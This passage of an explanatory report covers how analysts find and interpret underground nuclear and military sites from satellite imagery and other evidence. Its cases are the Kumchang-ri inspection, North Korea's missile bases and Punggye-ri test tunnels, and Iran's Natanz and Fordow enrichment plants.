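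North Korea then shifted its demand from cash to food. At talks in Geneva in January 1999, the North Korean negotiator, Kim Gye-gwan, said that the United States could offer a political or economic benefit in some other form, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 January, 1999* (1999). In late February North Korea demanded a million tons of grain, according to a chronology in Higgins's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. The two sides reached an agreement on 16 March that gave the United States access to the whole site and the right to return.

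In exchange for the inspection, North Korea received food aid and a pilot programme to help it grow potatoes. The Arms Control Association reported that Washington insisted the food was purely humanitarian. NTI counts 600,000 tons of food after the inspection and values it at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first asked for. That is $500 a ton, far above the price of wheat at the time, so the match may partly reflect how the food was valued.

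Some US officials suspected from the start that North Korea wanted them to find the site. They told NuclearFuel that it was too easy to detect for any other explanation, and that North Korea might be using it to press for an end to economic sanctions. North Korea did profit from the alarm, but if digging was already under way in 1989, this was a very slow and expensive way to attract attention. More likely, North Korea dug the tunnels for its own reasons and took advantage of the American interest once it saw how strong that interest was.

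### What the inspectors found

A State Department team of 14, including technical experts, arrived in North Korea on 18 May 1999 and inspected the site from 20 to 22 May. The department published its findings on 25 June, and the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces much of the text. After a tour with the local official in charge, the team spent two days underground and crossed the tunnels several times by a route it had planned itself. It measured and videotaped all the underground areas of the main complex. On the surface, it visited a substation, utility buildings and the dams, which were still under construction. The team saw no evidence that North Korea was hiding any part of the facility.

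The crews had almost finished digging, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the inspectors saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. In the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 28 May, spokesman James Rubin called the site "a hole in the ground". He said that American "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, had discovered it.

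According to FAS, the department concluded that Kumchang-ri did not contain a plutonium production reactor or a reprocessing plant, either completed or under construction. The site's size and layout made it "unsuitable" for a reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like those at Yongbyon. The department described it more mildly as "not well designed" for reprocessing. It added that North Korea could adapt such a large underground space for either purpose, but only "with substantial modifications". These conclusions do not mention uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. Gary Samore, then the senior non-proliferation official on the National Security Council staff, later said that the layout did not suit enrichment either.

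The tunnels reportedly ran for about 6 miles (10 kilometres). If that figure and the South Korean estimate of volume are both right, the average cross-section was about 40 square metres, or a passage roughly 6 metres wide and 6 or 7 high. Passages that size suit storage or light industry much better than a large graphite reactor. An analyst could have estimated the volume correctly from the spoil without being able to tell that the space was unsuitable for a reactor, because a large hall and a network of passages with the same volume produce the same amount of spoil.

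A second team visited in May 2000 and found conditions unchanged, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

### Cleared, unfinished or never nuclear

The first visit came nine months after the newspaper story, and sceptics suspected that North Korea had used the time to empty the site. According to the Arms Control Association, they pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people there before the inspectors came. Rubin replied that construction was not far enough along for any relevant equipment to be there, and that the United States had other ways of monitoring the site.

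The bare rock is strong evidence that North Korea had not cleared out a reactor or reprocessing plant. A crew can drive machines away in a few nights, but either facility would also need foundations, thick concrete shielding and pipework, which are very hard to remove without leaving marks. Crates of parts, however, could have come and gone without a trace. The State Department's list of agreed activities covers measuring, filming and photographing, but does not mention dust sampling, which might have revealed nuclear material. The extra traffic may have been the builders removing their own equipment.

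It is harder to rule out that the site was an unfinished nuclear project. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 23 June, Rubin said that suspicions remained and that the department had negotiated repeat visits for this situation. He had argued earlier that the visits would also deter North Korea from misusing the site. If he was right, the lack of progress by May 2000 is weak evidence about the original plan, because North Korea might have abandoned it once the Americans were coming back. The layout is better evidence, because the crews had almost finished digging and should have excavated a reactor hall by then, but there was none.

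The suspicion of a reactor was most likely wrong, and the suspicion of reprocessing probably was too. North Korea has never convincingly explained what the tunnels were for. NTI cites a defector's claim that they vented fumes from an underground uranium mill at Mount Cheonma, about 30 kilometres away. That would require a ventilation duct of that length, and the inspectors found no equipment in the tunnels.

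The analysts may still have been right to suspect the district. Cole (2000), in the brief, unsourced news item *Korea*, says that North Korea refused to allow an inspection of a second underground site nearby and denied that it existed. Albright and Faragasso (2026) give more detailed evidence of weapons work in the area. In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, they identify a probable test site for the explosives in nuclear weapons one kilometre from the tunnels.

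Several Asian officials had told Albright and Faragasso's institute that there was an explosive test site near Kumchang-ri, but not where it was. The researchers searched the area on Google Earth and found a bunker beside a cleared pad, with likely blast craters 5 to 7.8 metres wide. Another group had labelled the same place a missile launch site. Even if Albright and Faragasso are right, open-air explosive tests a kilometre away would not show that the tunnels held a reactor, and the earliest image they cite is from 2010. The Korea Times (2026) reports a suspected uranium enrichment plant in Kusong, to the south, that neither Seoul nor Washington had officially recognised.

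### The anatomy of a false alarm

American analysts underestimated what was underground at Sharapovo but made the opposite mistake at Kumchang-ri. The imagery correctly showed a large excavation, but analysts wrongly inferred from its size and the crew digging it that it was meant for a nuclear facility. Undisclosed intelligence may have contributed to the error, so nobody outside government can say how much of it came from misreading the photographs.

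In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones made the most useful criticism before anyone had been inside the site. He was a former State Department desk officer for North Korea and had seen on his visits how heavily the country relied on underground facilities for many purposes. He argued that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy, and that the United States should demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

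Hypothetical figures can illustrate his point about how common such tunnels are. Suppose that one in 50 of North Korea's large tunnel projects was nuclear, and that the Yongbyon crew was ten times as likely to work on a nuclear project as on any other. The odds of a nuclear purpose would start at 1 to 49, and the crew's presence would raise them to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17 percent. Even with this striking clue, a non-nuclear purpose would remain more likely. The wiring, water supply and guards would raise the probability very little, because almost any large underground military project would have them, and an analyst who counted each as a separate confirmation would soon be much too confident.

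A 17 percent chance would still have been a good reason to ask for access. At that probability, an inspection is worthwhile if missing a secret reactor would do more than about five times as much harm as a needless visit. It very probably would have, since a hidden reactor could have given North Korea a new supply of plutonium, while the visit required some months of diplomacy and some food. The administration could have made that case to Congress and South Korea without telling them that North Korea intended to build a reactor under the mountain.

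## North Korea's missile bases and nuclear test tunnels

Kumchang-ri was one tunnel project among thousands. American bombing destroyed most of North Korea's industry in the Korean War of 1950–53, and in 1963 the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, wrote that the whole nation must dig itself into the ground for protection. The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003) reported that workers underground were making everything of military use, down to the buttons on soldiers' uniforms. Lim Young Sun, a defector who had spent 13 years in a tunnel-building bureau, told the newspaper that crews dug sideways into mountains because they lacked good waterproofing and wanted to stay above the water table. Every such tunnel needs a portal on a hillside, which helps an observer find it. But most hills in the countryside have a portal, so seeing one reveals very little about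 what is behind it.

### How many there are

Published estimates of the number of underground facilities in North Korea range from about 2,500 to 14,000. In 2003 a South Korean intelligence source told The Seattle Times that there were several hundred large underground factories and more than 10,000 smaller facilities. Joseph Bermudez, a specialist on the North Korean military, estimated the total at 11,000 to 14,000. In 2005 officials of South Korea's National Intelligence Service put it at 8,200, including 180 munitions factories, according to Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Underground Facilities* (2005). In 2015 a South Korean army major, Park Sung-man, wrote in a military journal that the United States believed there were 6,000 to 8,000 (Stars and Stripes, 2015). The Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea Military Power* (2021) says only that there are "thousands".

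Estimates of how many underground facilities North Korea has differ at least partly because people counted different things. Jacob Bogle, who maps the country from satellite images, argues in AccessDPRK's *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022) that a figure of 14,000 would have to include civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers that are barely underground. North Korea also keeps an estimated 13,000 heavy guns in mountain bunkers near the border, so the total depends heavily on whether each gun's shelter counts as a facility.

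The evidence behind the official figures is thin. Park wrote that the US military depended completely on the memories of defectors, which might be inaccurate. This may be true of the underground passages that most concerned him, through which North Korea's leaders could flee Pyongyang, but it is hard to believe of underground sites in general, because the United States has so many satellites. The DIA presumably has secret evidence, but in public it cites only a 2013 journal article and a 2003 page on Rense.com, a website known for conspiracy theories, for its figure of "thousands". The agency may have cited open sources to protect secret ones, but its figure cannot be used to check the others independently.

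Bogle's own count of about 2,500 sites is the easiest for an outsider to check, because he can point to each one on a satellite image. It is a minimum, since commercial images rarely reveal a shelter under a block of flats. His estimates of size are much less certain. At many sites the crews have carted the spoil away, so he has only the distance between entrances to work from, and he admits that this shows only that a tunnel exists. At the Tonghungsan Machine Plant, a suspected maker of missile parts, he estimates at least 291,000 square metres of underground space by connecting the visible entrances and spoil heaps. The actual area could be smaller, because a few narrow tunnels could connect the same points.

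### The missile bases

Bermudez now studies North Korea's missile bases for Beyond Parallel, a CSIS project that publishes satellite analysis of the country. The project counts about 15 to 20 undeclared missile bases and support sites. According to CSIS's overview, they look nothing like missile bases in the United States, Russia or China. Defectors have described silos and mountainsides that split open, but neither satellite images nor other public sources have confirmed that any exist.

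North Korea mounts its missiles on large lorries. CSIS expects these launchers to leave their bases in a crisis, collect warheads from special units and fire from sites surveyed in advance. A base therefore needs barracks, roads, workshops and a tunnel wide enough for a launcher, but not a launch pad, which would be much easier to recognise.

CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* (2025) uses 35 satellite images to describe the Sinpung-dong base, 27 kilometres from the Chinese border. The base covers about 22 square kilometres and runs for 4.8 kilometres up a narrow wooded valley and into four side valleys. Images from 1984 and 1995 show only small-scale farming and logging there. Crews started building around 2004 and had largely finished by 2014.

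Most of the base's buildings could belong to any army camp or village. The lower valley has a checkpoint, officers' houses, large greenhouses, vehicle workshops and a headquarters with a parade ground. Farther up are two drive-through shelters, each about 35 by 17 metres, where CSIS believes crews arm, fuel and test missiles. Together the shelters cover about 1,200 square metres, or about 1/18,000 of the base's area. Beyond them are the two portals of the underground facility, each about 5.5 metres wide and 258 metres apart in a straight line.

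The builders also left little spoil to measure. The portals are 20 to 40 metres above streams that flood, so crews built large ramps up to them, probably using much of the rock from the tunnel. They covered the shelters with soil and planted trees and bushes. As the plants have grown, the shelters and portals have become hard to find except in winter. The most useful images are therefore from 2011 to 2014, when the concrete and bare rock were still exposed.

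At most of the bases, a protective berm, a large bank of rock and soil, stands in front of each portal to shield it from attack. Few other tunnels would need a berm, so it also helps image analysts recognize a missile base. But Sinpung-dong has no berms at its portals, and neither does at least one portal at Hoejung-ni, another base near the border, where the tunnel opens straight onto a bridge and CSIS saw no room for one. CSIS associates both bases with intercontinental missiles, so an analyst who searched only for berms could miss two of the most important sites.

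At the Yusang-ni base, CSIS found two portals on opposite sides of a ridge, about 400 metres apart, and at least three probable air shafts on the ridge above. This is good evidence that the portals lead to one large facility. According to CSIS, the Yongnim base resembles Sinpung-dong, with buildings spread along a wooded valley and two drive-through shelters of the same kind.

Analysts cannot always identify a structure, even after carefully studying good images. Two open structures at Sinpung-dong, banked with earth and roughly the size of a missile launcher, have not changed since 2014. Analysts first took them for tunnel entrances, then for a type of launch position, and now think they may be unfinished warehouses.

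The number of missiles is even less certain. CSIS estimates that Sinpung-dong has six to nine intercontinental missiles, but says there is no reliable information on the unit's size. The estimate assumes a brigade of three battalions, which works out at two or three launchers each. In May 2025 the DIA estimated that North Korea had deployed "10 or fewer" such missiles in total, according to *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. If both estimates are right, most of the force is in this one valley. 38 North found the DIA's figure surprisingly low.

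### Punggye-ri

North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, under Mount Mantap at the Punggye-ri test site in the north-east. The Committee for Human Rights in North Korea (HRNK) describes four tunnels there, each running hundreds of metres through volcanic deposits and basalt towards a core of granite or similar rock.

Satellites detected tunnelling long before anyone could be sure of its purpose. In June 2005 the head of South Korea's intelligence service, Ko Young-koo, told members of parliament that South Korea and the United States had been monitoring a tunnel "of indeterminate use" in the Kilju area, where Punggye-ri is, since the late 1990s. He said he would expect a nuclear test site to have an observation post, more buildings and a lot of people and supplies, and there were none. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test 16 months later. Ko may well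 have been right that no test was close, but at that stage observers could not distinguish a test tunnel from any other tunnel.

Seismometers abroad recorded the nuclear explosions. The last and largest, in September 2017, registered as magnitude 6.3. Because the explosions had shown what the tunnels were for, analysts of satellite images could concentrate on how far the work had progressed and whether another test was coming.

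Before 2018, analysts mainly tracked tunnelling by the size of the spoil heap, which grew as the tunnel lengthened. They also looked for mine carts, which crews use to bring rock out. Carts that appear or move between images suggest that digging is under way. 38 North saw carts, equipment and netting move at the West Portal in autumn 2017, after months of quiet there, according to a Japan Times passage reprinted in FXStreet's *Satellite images spot increased activity at N. Korean nuclear test site* (2017).

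North Korea blew up the tunnel entrances at Punggye-ri in front of foreign journalists on 24 May 2018, shortly before Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump. There was little evidence that the explosions had destroyed the tunnels beyond the entrances. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2021) predicted that satellites would be able to see any attempt to dig the entrances out again. Satellite images showed the first signs of such work in March 2022.

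The crews dug a new entrance to Tunnel 3, the former South Portal, beside the old one, leaving the rubble in place. On 26 April a dark, sharp-edged shadow marked the opening, but 38 North saw so little excavated rock that it was unsure whether the entrance was finished. Two weeks later the analysts found grey rock from the tunnel spread over the access road and a lorry carrying material of the same colour. If crews were already removing rock in April, the small amount visible then was a misleading sign of their progress.

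38 North thought the crews were probably repairing a dirt road damaged every year by floods and frost, but warned that estimates of the tunnel's length would now be less precise. Bogle assumes that North Korea removes spoil from other sites to hide their size. Analysts can rarely tell the motive from an image, and they lose the same information either way.

Other visible signs partly replaced the heap as evidence of work. By 10 May, power cables ran into the new entrance from a type of shelter used for ventilation and electrical equipment, which suggested that the crew was fitting out the tunnel. By August, 38 North had counted more than ten new buildings since March, a sign of long-term plans. Rain had meanwhile damaged the road to the other tunnels and delayed any work there. In January 2023, 38 North inferred from cleared snow and footpaths that people were still entering and leaving Tunnel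 3. The DIA believes that North Korea probably schedules some activities for night or cloudy weather to avoid satellites, but tracks left in snow at those times can remain visible for days.

Water draining from a tunnel is a weaker clue to activity because groundwater also seeps out of abandoned tunnels, so drainage is informative mainly when it changes. CSIS's *Punggye-ri Update* (2023) reported water draining from the portal of Tunnel 3 and described it as normal. The same images showed a finished road and two small new buildings at Tunnel 4, the former West Portal, though the tunnel's entrance was still collapsed.

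The work then slowed. 38 North found in September 2024 that floods had washed out bridges on the way to the tunnels, and saw no recent work at Tunnel 3 or Tunnel 4. In November 2025, South Korea's military intelligence agency told parliament that Tunnel 3 was physically ready for a test if Kim ordered one. Daily NK, a Seoul news site that covers the North, then examined new satellite images and found that the other three tunnels were closed and saw no sign of an imminent test.

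North Korea had still not conducted a seventh test by September 2026. A study in *Science* that month, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, found 1,399 earthquakes around the mountain between 2008 and 2025. The explosions had damaged the rock and reactivated old faults, and the earthquakes became more frequent after the 2017 test instead of dying away.

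Many people expected a test in 2022. Four years later, the conclusions drawn from the images about the tunnel appear to have been right, but the images could not show when Kim would decide to use it. 38 North therefore distinguishes between a tunnel that could host a test and a test that is about to happen, and it looks for a rise in vehicles and people near the entrance before warning that a test is imminent.

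### Why a good sign can still mislead

Analysts know which mountain to watch at Punggye-ri. Finding an unknown nuclear site among thousands of tunnels is much harder, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose North Korea has 5,000 tunnels, 10 of them nuclear, and that a sign such as an unusual ventilation system is present at 90 percent of the nuclear tunnels and only 5 percent of the others. Analysts would then expect to find the sign at 9 nuclear tunnels and about 250 others.

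The sign will appear at 9 of the 10 nuclear sites and at 5 percent of the other 4,990, or about 250. The analysts will have a list of about 259 sites, of which 9, or 3.5 percent, are nuclear. The share is this low because non-nuclear sites are 499 times as numerous, even though the sign is 18 times as common at nuclear sites.

A second sign helps a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning that an ordinary tunnel with the first sign is no more likely than any other ordinary tunnel to have the second, and the same is true among nuclear sites. The table is for the case where every sign is as good as the first and analysts keep only the sites that have all of them.

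| Independent signs required | Nuclear sites on the list | Other sites on the list | Nuclear share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |
| One | 9 | about 250 | 3.5% |
| Two | about 8 | about 12 | 39% |
| Three | about 7 | fewer than 1 | 92% |

Each extra sign the analysts require also makes them drop some nuclear sites, and by the third they have dropped nearly three of the ten. A government that knew which signs they were looking for could try to remove one.

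Independent signs are hard to find, because signs such as guards and wiring tend to occur together, as they did at Kumchang-ri. If half of the 250 wrongly flagged sites also had the second sign, about 125 would stay on the list, and the share of nuclear sites on it would rise only to 6 percent.

The invented numbers are not wildly unrealistic. Bogle wrote in 2025 that only a few dozen of North Korea's thousands of underground sites are connected with its nuclear and missile programmes, according to AccessDPRK. Hagap, in the north-west, became publicly known in 1998 as a possible uranium enrichment plant. Bogle thinks it may instead be a vault for the national archives, partly because North Korea was also digging at a museum of gifts to its leaders 8 kilometres away, though he considers this only slight support. Sonjesan, north-east of Pyongyang, has four entrances and at least 100,000 cubic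 metres of excavated rock. Its security is not particularly tight, and its purpose is unknown. Bogle's *Tunnels to Nowhere* (AccessDPRK, 2022) describes four more tunnels that he cannot explain.

### How analysts narrow the search

Analysts usually start from a cue, which changes the odds before they look at any images. If a reliable defector narrowed the search to a district with 50 tunnels, one of them nuclear, the sign from the calculation above would leave three or four sites. About 27 percent of those would be nuclear, nearly eight times the share in the nationwide search. Bermudez works roughly this way. He has interviewed defectors and officials about North Korea's missile sites since 1985, and compares their accounts with declassified documents and satellite images.

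Defectors often know only part of what analysts need. One man, whom The Seattle Times calls K, spent nine years at an underground weapons site near the Chinese border. He carried sealed cartons along a corridor that ran nearly 800 yards (about 730 metres) into a mountain. Some of his colleagues said the plant made chemical weapons, but everything was wrapped in zinc and he never found out. His account would be very useful for locating the site but much less so for determining its purpose.

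The best second sign comes from photographs published by North Korean state media. In September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced that it had identified a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. IAEA analysts had compared satellite images from the plant's construction with state media photographs of a visit by Kim in June, according to Tothemaonline's *Αποκάλυψη Wall Street Journal*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The photographs showed the purpose of a building that the satellite images had located. This method works only when the government chooses to publish pictures. The IAEA, whose inspectors have been out of the country since 2009, still does not know how much equipment is inside.

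### Bases that governments already knew

Because the CSIS studies relied on cues, one can object that the "hidden" bases were hidden only from the public. CSIS's own work contains evidence for this. In a note to the Sinpung-dong study, Bermudez says he first heard the base's name in conversations with defence and intelligence officials in the 2010s. News reports had also mentioned a missile base in the area for years, under various place names. At Hoejung-ni, CSIS relied on "informed sources" when it said that a unit with intercontinental missiles would probably move in.

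The objection weakens Sinpung-dong as an example of successful concealment, though it does not make the studies wrong. CSIS accurately calls the bases undeclared, and it describes its work on Sinpung-dong as the first detailed confirmation from open sources. The public went without a detailed account of the base for the 21 years between the start of construction and the CSIS report, but officials had a name for it by 2019 at the latest and may have watched construction from the start.

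The studies also cannot show how many bases remain undiscovered. A researcher who starts with places that officials and defectors have mentioned will mostly find bases that somebody already knew about. The total of 15 to 20 is therefore a count of known sites and could easily leave out others.

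## Natanz, enrichment halls built in a pit and covered with earth

Officials apparently knew of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, before the public did, as with some of North Korea's missile bases. Its builders used cut-and-cover for the main halls, building them in a pit and covering them with earth, and commercial satellites photographed part of the work.

A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas in thousands of tubes to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in reactors and bombs. The plant suits an underground site because the machines are slim, stand close together on a level floor and need little besides steady electricity, cooling and ventilation.

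### Digging, roofing and burying the halls

Construction began in about 2000, according to *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002), the statement in which an Iranian opposition group made the site public. The pit was almost 25 metres deep and held two large centrifuge halls and, between them, a smaller building for feeding uranium gas in and drawing it off.

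Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, measured each hall at about 190 by 170 metres and the support building at about 7,700 square metres. Brannan and Albright (2006), in *New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran*, gave 160 by 170 metres for each hall. The walls were reportedly a little over 2 metres thick, too thin to explain the 30-metre difference, so the later figure is probably a new measurement. Even if the smaller figures are right, crews must have dug out about 1.5 million cubic metres of ground, nearly four times the reported volume of the tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

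Brannan and Albright put four images in order to show how the halls disappeared:

| Date of image | What it showed |
|---|---|
| September 2002 | Soil over both centrifuge halls, with lorries and steamrollers laying a grey material, possibly cement, on top; posts inside the roofless support building |
| February 2003 | What looked like concrete slabs on top of the grey layer |
| June 2003 | Earth going over the slabs |
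| January 2006 | Halls, tunnels and other underground works all under earth |

From the February image, Albright and Hinderstein thought in March 2003 that the roofs were unfinished, and they could not tell whether Iran would put more buildings on top or just cover them with soil. When compared with later images, the February image appeared to show a protective cover being laid.

The finished roofs are reportedly 8 metres below the surface. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) contrasts this with the much deeper mountain plant at Fordow and the newer, also much deeper, tunnels just south of Natanz.

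### Who knew, and when

Mark Hibbs, a reporter for NuclearFuel, gave the most detailed account of what governments knew, which Jeffrey Lewis quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Western officials told Hibbs in December 2002 that US analysts had been growing more suspicious of Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and information about what Iran was buying. Around mid-2002, the United States gave the IAEA the site's exact coordinates, and a few of the agency's staff began studying commercial images of it.

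The first cue may have come from an informant. Lewis cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner was a member of the Khan network, which smuggled nuclear technology, and he stayed in the network to identify its customers.

The public learned of Natanz on 14 August 2002 from Alireza Jafarzadeh, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran. He said that the government was disguising the project as a scheme to fight desertification, and he gave the Tehran street address of a front company, Kala-Electric. Guards had turned away the deputy governor of the province. The group called Natanz a nuclear fuel production plant with a research laboratory, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), but Jafarzadeh's prepared remarks did not mention enrichment.

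Lewis believes that someone leaked American intelligence to the group, which then got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Satellites could not have provided the street address or the story about the deputy governor, so the group either had its own informants or heard from an intelligence service that did. US officials had an obvious interest in claiming that they already knew, but Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, also confirmed the mid-2002 date to the Associated Press, according to Lewis.

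The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used the opposition's rough description of the location to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a satellite company. It found an image from 16 September 2002, a month after the announcement. On 12 December the institute published its assessment that Natanz was most likely a gas centrifuge plant and unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant. It based this assessment on confidential sources as well as the image. CNN (2002) reported that US intelligence officials had reached the same view.

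Iran had told the IAEA in September 2002 that it was building new facilities for its nuclear fuel programme, according to the Arms Control Association. ElBaradei planned to visit in December, but Iran asked him to postpone. President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the plant on 9 February 2003, and IAEA officials visited on 21 February. They found an above-ground pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges running without uranium, and parts for another 1,000. Iran did not plan to start installing centrifuges in the main plant until early 2005, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003).

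Keeping Natanz secret was not necessarily illegal. Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to admit inspectors to a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) therefore concluded that failing to disclose the site was not a violation if Iran had not yet run any nuclear material through the centrifuges.

### What the open pit revealed

Outsiders could measure the plant's floor area from the pit. Albright and Hinderstein took the two halls' combined area as about 60,000 square metres, allowed roughly one square metre per centrifuge, and estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000. Iran planned for more than 50,000. The match is a poor test of the method, because the estimate came three weeks after the IAEA visit and drew on information besides the images.

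The floor area of a hall shows only how many centrifuges a government has made room for. By June 2025 Iran had installed just over 18,400 centrifuges in the underground halls, little more than a third of the number it had planned.

The size of the halls also could not show whether Iran wanted reactor fuel or bombs. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the finished plant would have a capacity of up to 250,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. That was far more than a weapons programme needed, and was consistent with Iran's statement that it wanted fuel for power reactors. But by their estimate, 10,000 units, or 4 percent of that capacity, would be enough for three nuclear weapons a year.

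The September 2002 image also showed the inside of the support building and a road leading down to the halls. By February 2003 a roof covered almost the whole building, and much of the road was underground. A researcher who first looked at Natanz in 2006 would have seen fences, service buildings and bare earth, and could not have measured the halls directly. The U.S. State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that the covering pointed to "a secret underground site", according to the encyclopedia article *Iranian Nuclear Programs*. Covering the halls was also a sensible precaution against bombing, whatever Iran meant to do in them.

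Iran could hide what it did inside the buried halls, but images taken during construction still showed where they were. In 2025 Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, laid one of these images over one taken after an American strike and found that the bomb hole was directly above the hall that contained the centrifuges.

### Reading a site's electricity supply

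The buried halls still needed electricity from the surface. An analyst who can see a power line can estimate the most it could deliver. For the three-wire alternating current that most grids use, the maximum power is about 1.73 times the voltage times the current in each wire. Higher voltages need wider gaps between the wires and longer insulators, so an analyst can roughly estimate the voltage from a sharp image of the towers. At 400 amps per wire, a 20-kilovolt line carries at most about 14 megawatts and a 63-kilovolt line about 44.

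The power line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Higher-capacity transformers have larger tanks and more cooling radiators, so these features give a second estimate of capacity. Both estimates are upper limits on the power the site uses, because operators often install a spare transformer in case one fails, and a new site may use only a fraction of its supply for years.

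Backup generators need exhausts, radiators and fuel tanks, and their combined capacity indicates how much of the site's load must stay on during a power cut. A storage tunnel might need only enough backup power for lights and pumps. If the generators could replace most of the grid supply, the site probably contains machinery that has to keep running.

These methods are better for monitoring a known centrifuge plant than for finding a secret one. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. At that rate, a plant producing 250,000 units a year would draw an average of 1.4 megawatts. Iran's early machines were less efficient, and cooling and ventilation add to the total, but the plant's demand would still look like that of an ordinary factory. Gaseous diffusion, an older way of enriching uranium, takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, so a diffusion plant of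 the same capacity would need nearly 70 megawatts.

A builder can bury the last stretch of power cable, but the place where the overhead line stops still suggests roughly where the power goes in. Noon Post's *Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security saw overhead lines change to buried cables near a probable ventilation shaft at the tunnels south of Natanz.

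### Cutting the power

An attacker can use the same information to disable a buried plant without breaking through its roof. The rotor of Iran's basic centrifuge turns about 1,000 times a second, and at certain lower speeds it resonates and can shake itself apart. In a planned shutdown, operators remove the gas and control how the machines slow down. If both the main and backup power fail, the rotors slow down uncontrolled with gas still inside, and some may hit their casings.

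On 11 April 2021 an attack on Natanz's power network caused an outage that damaged centrifuges in the halls. Iran called it "nuclear terrorism", according to Noon Post.

Israel attacked the power supply much more thoroughly on 13 June 2025, the first day of a 12-day war. It destroyed the substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators, according to *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (Grossi, 2025). This equipment served the buried halls, and losing the backups along with the substation left the centrifuges there without protection against a sudden stop.

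Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board on 16 June that there was no indication of a physical attack on the underground hall, but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges, according to the IAEA. In an interview the same day, he said the machines had probably been "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether", according to the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *IAEA chief says most machines at Iran’s top nuclear site likely destroyed* (2025) put the number in operation at roughly 15,000. In both statements, Grossi inferred the damage from the loss of power, since no inspector had gone inside.

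On 20 June Grossi changed the IAEA's earlier view of the physical attack, telling the UN Security Council that ground-penetrating weapons appeared to have struck the main hall on the first day. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* describes two or three small craters above the halls in an image from 14 June, so evidence of a strike existed two days before Grossi told the board there was none. The craters were easy to miss because this type of weapon directs most of its blast downwards.

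After that, outsiders could not tell how much of the damage came from the power cut and how much from the bombs. The cause matters for the idle centrifuges, which only the bombs could have damaged. If about 15,000 of the 18,400 centrifuges were running, some 3,400 were idle. Albright and Faragasso report that even Israeli officials were unsure how well the first bombs had worked.

On 22 June the United States dropped two GBU-57s, its heaviest conventional bunker-busting bombs, on the main halls. Albright and Faragasso think the second may have followed the first through the same hole. In September the IAEA reported "indications of direct impacts on the underground enrichment halls". Eight metres of cover would have given little protection against such a bomb. The power cut probably wrecked most of the centrifuges that were running, but the evidence for that is still indirect.

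### The halls since the war

Albright and colleagues found that by November 2025 Iran had filled and capped the hole above the hall. They could not tell whether anyone had been inside. The substation, generators and main power building were still in ruins. Iran had also moved at least 19 large cooling units from their usual positions and spread them around the site, probably to protect them from another attack. Albright and colleagues took this as further evidence that the plant was not running, because working halls would have needed the cooling.

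The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026 and hit Natanz within days. WDEF's *Satellite images show damage to Iran’s Natanz nuclear facility* describes damage around the vehicle entrances to the underground plant. David Albright, the institute's president, identified two of three destroyed buildings as personnel entrances to the halls, according to StratNews Global. He suggested that the halls might still contain "recoverable centrifuges". The choice of targets is weak evidence for that, because the attackers may have wanted to keep Iran out of the halls regardless of what was inside.

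Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025 by 13 November 2026, when the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the 2025 war, inspectors worked at Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Since the war, Iran has given the agency no information about the condition of the halls, and inspectors have recently been able to visit only one nuclear facility, the Bushehr power station, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

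## Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain

Iran tunnelled its second enrichment plant into a mountain near Qom, about 95 kilometres south-west of Tehran, so satellites could not photograph the halls under construction as they had at Natanz. Western intelligence agencies had watched the tunnels for years, thinking they were a military store, and appear to have learned their real purpose mainly from human sources. In 2025 the United States bombed the plant through ventilation points that satellites had recorded during construction.

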